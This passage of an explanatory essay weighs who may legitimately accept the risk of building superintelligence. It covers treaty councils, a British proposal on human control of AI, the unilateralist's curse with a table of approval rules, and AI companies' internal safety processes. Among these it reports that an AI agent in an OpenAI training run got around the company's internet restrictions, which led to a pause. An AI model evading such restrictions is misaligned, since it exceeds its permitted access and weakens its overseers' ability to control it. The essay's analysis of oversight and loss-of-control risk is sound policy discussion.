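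Governments are not neutral judges either. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push the work from companies into military projects, which would have less openness and democratic oversight. The government would then be judging the risk of its own programme.

In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would control the council that could end the ban. They defend this on practical grounds. The two countries lead AI development, no agreement can work without them, and a treaty can adapt faster if few parties have to approve a change. But the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people, and China does not hold competitive national elections. Other countries would give up the right to build superintelligence and have no vote on when somebody else could build it.

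Scher and colleagues compare requiring two governments to agree with what they expect by default, which is that a private company builds superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people control it. Requiring two governments to agree is better than that. The treaty could also let the council keep its power to tighten the restrictions quickly, but require approval from a much larger group of countries to lift the ban. Speed is valuable when someone discovers a secret project, but much less so when countries are deciding whether to take an irreversible risk.

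Britain has proposed involving more countries. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office said he wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. About two-thirds of the world's people live in G20 member countries, even without counting most of the African Union.

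Most proposals address who may accept the risk of losing control, but the word "always" in Burnham's principle suggests that nobody may deliberately give up control, even by a unanimous vote. There is a precedent in the law on slavery, which does not let people sell themselves. Permanent loss of control would also bind later generations, who could not reverse the choice. However, the principle does not settle how much risk of accidentally losing control is acceptable, because a plan meant to keep humans in control can still fail.

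### When the least cautious decides

So far we have considered each candidate as if it were the only one deciding. But several companies and states may be able to build superintelligence, and if any one of them goes ahead, it has decided for all the others. The philosophers Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises even if everyone involved means well, because the one most likely to act is the one that has most underestimated the danger.

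Suppose nine developers judge the same plan, and each independently has a 10% chance of judging it wrongly. The table shows what happens under four rules.

| Developers who must approve | Chance that a dangerous plan goes ahead | Chance that a safe plan is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 61% | One in a billion |
| At least five | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| At least seven | 3 in a million | 5% |
| All nine | One in a billion | 61% |

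If extinction is much worse than delay, requiring seven approvals looks better than requiring five. Real developers would make many of the same mistakes, so the small figures in the table are too optimistic. The 61% for a single approval is too high for the same reason, but adding more independent developers still makes it more likely that someone wrongly goes ahead.

Competition strengthens the effect, because a developer that holds back expects a rival to take its place. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. If every developer reasons this way, each can truthfully say that its own restraint would change little, but together they produce the outcome that each says it cannot prevent. Their prediction may be correct, but it doesn't entitle any of them to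 accept the risk for other people without their permission.

### Who decides now

AI companies currently decide whether to accept the risk. The best argument for this is that they know their own systems and can stop work within hours, while a treaty might take years. But they bear the smallest fraction of the risk and collect a large part of the gains. By Hansson's argument, they can get real consent from their employees and customers, but those people can agree only for themselves.

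Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. This process may produce careful decisions, but everyone with a formal role in it answers to OpenAI, and people outside the company have no vote.

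OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026 followed this pattern. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run found a way around OpenAI's internet restrictions. The company stopped that run and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said the pause would last until it had verified the fix and done further security testing. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that the company resumed training on October 1, after 11 days. OpenAI thus decided when to stop, what would count as safe enough to restart, and when it had met that condition.

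The episode shows that a company will sometimes stop at its own expense. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how, by November, the company required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. These measures improve how OpenAI judges the risk, but the company still makes that judgment itself.

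When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but if it was wrong to continue, OpenAI's pause would not have protected anyone from that mistake.

OpenAI has since called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, in a post by Altman and Greg Brockman summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would move as confidence in safety grew. Altman and Brockman argue that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and that shared rules would help prevent this. They do not say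 where the first limit should be.

If every leading company followed such rules, the least cautious of them could no longer decide for the rest. That would make a reckless decision less likely, but an agreement among developers gives them no more right to accept the risk for everyone than each had before. The girl in Azerbaijan would still need a representative who could refuse on her behalf, and the developers would have to accept the refusal.
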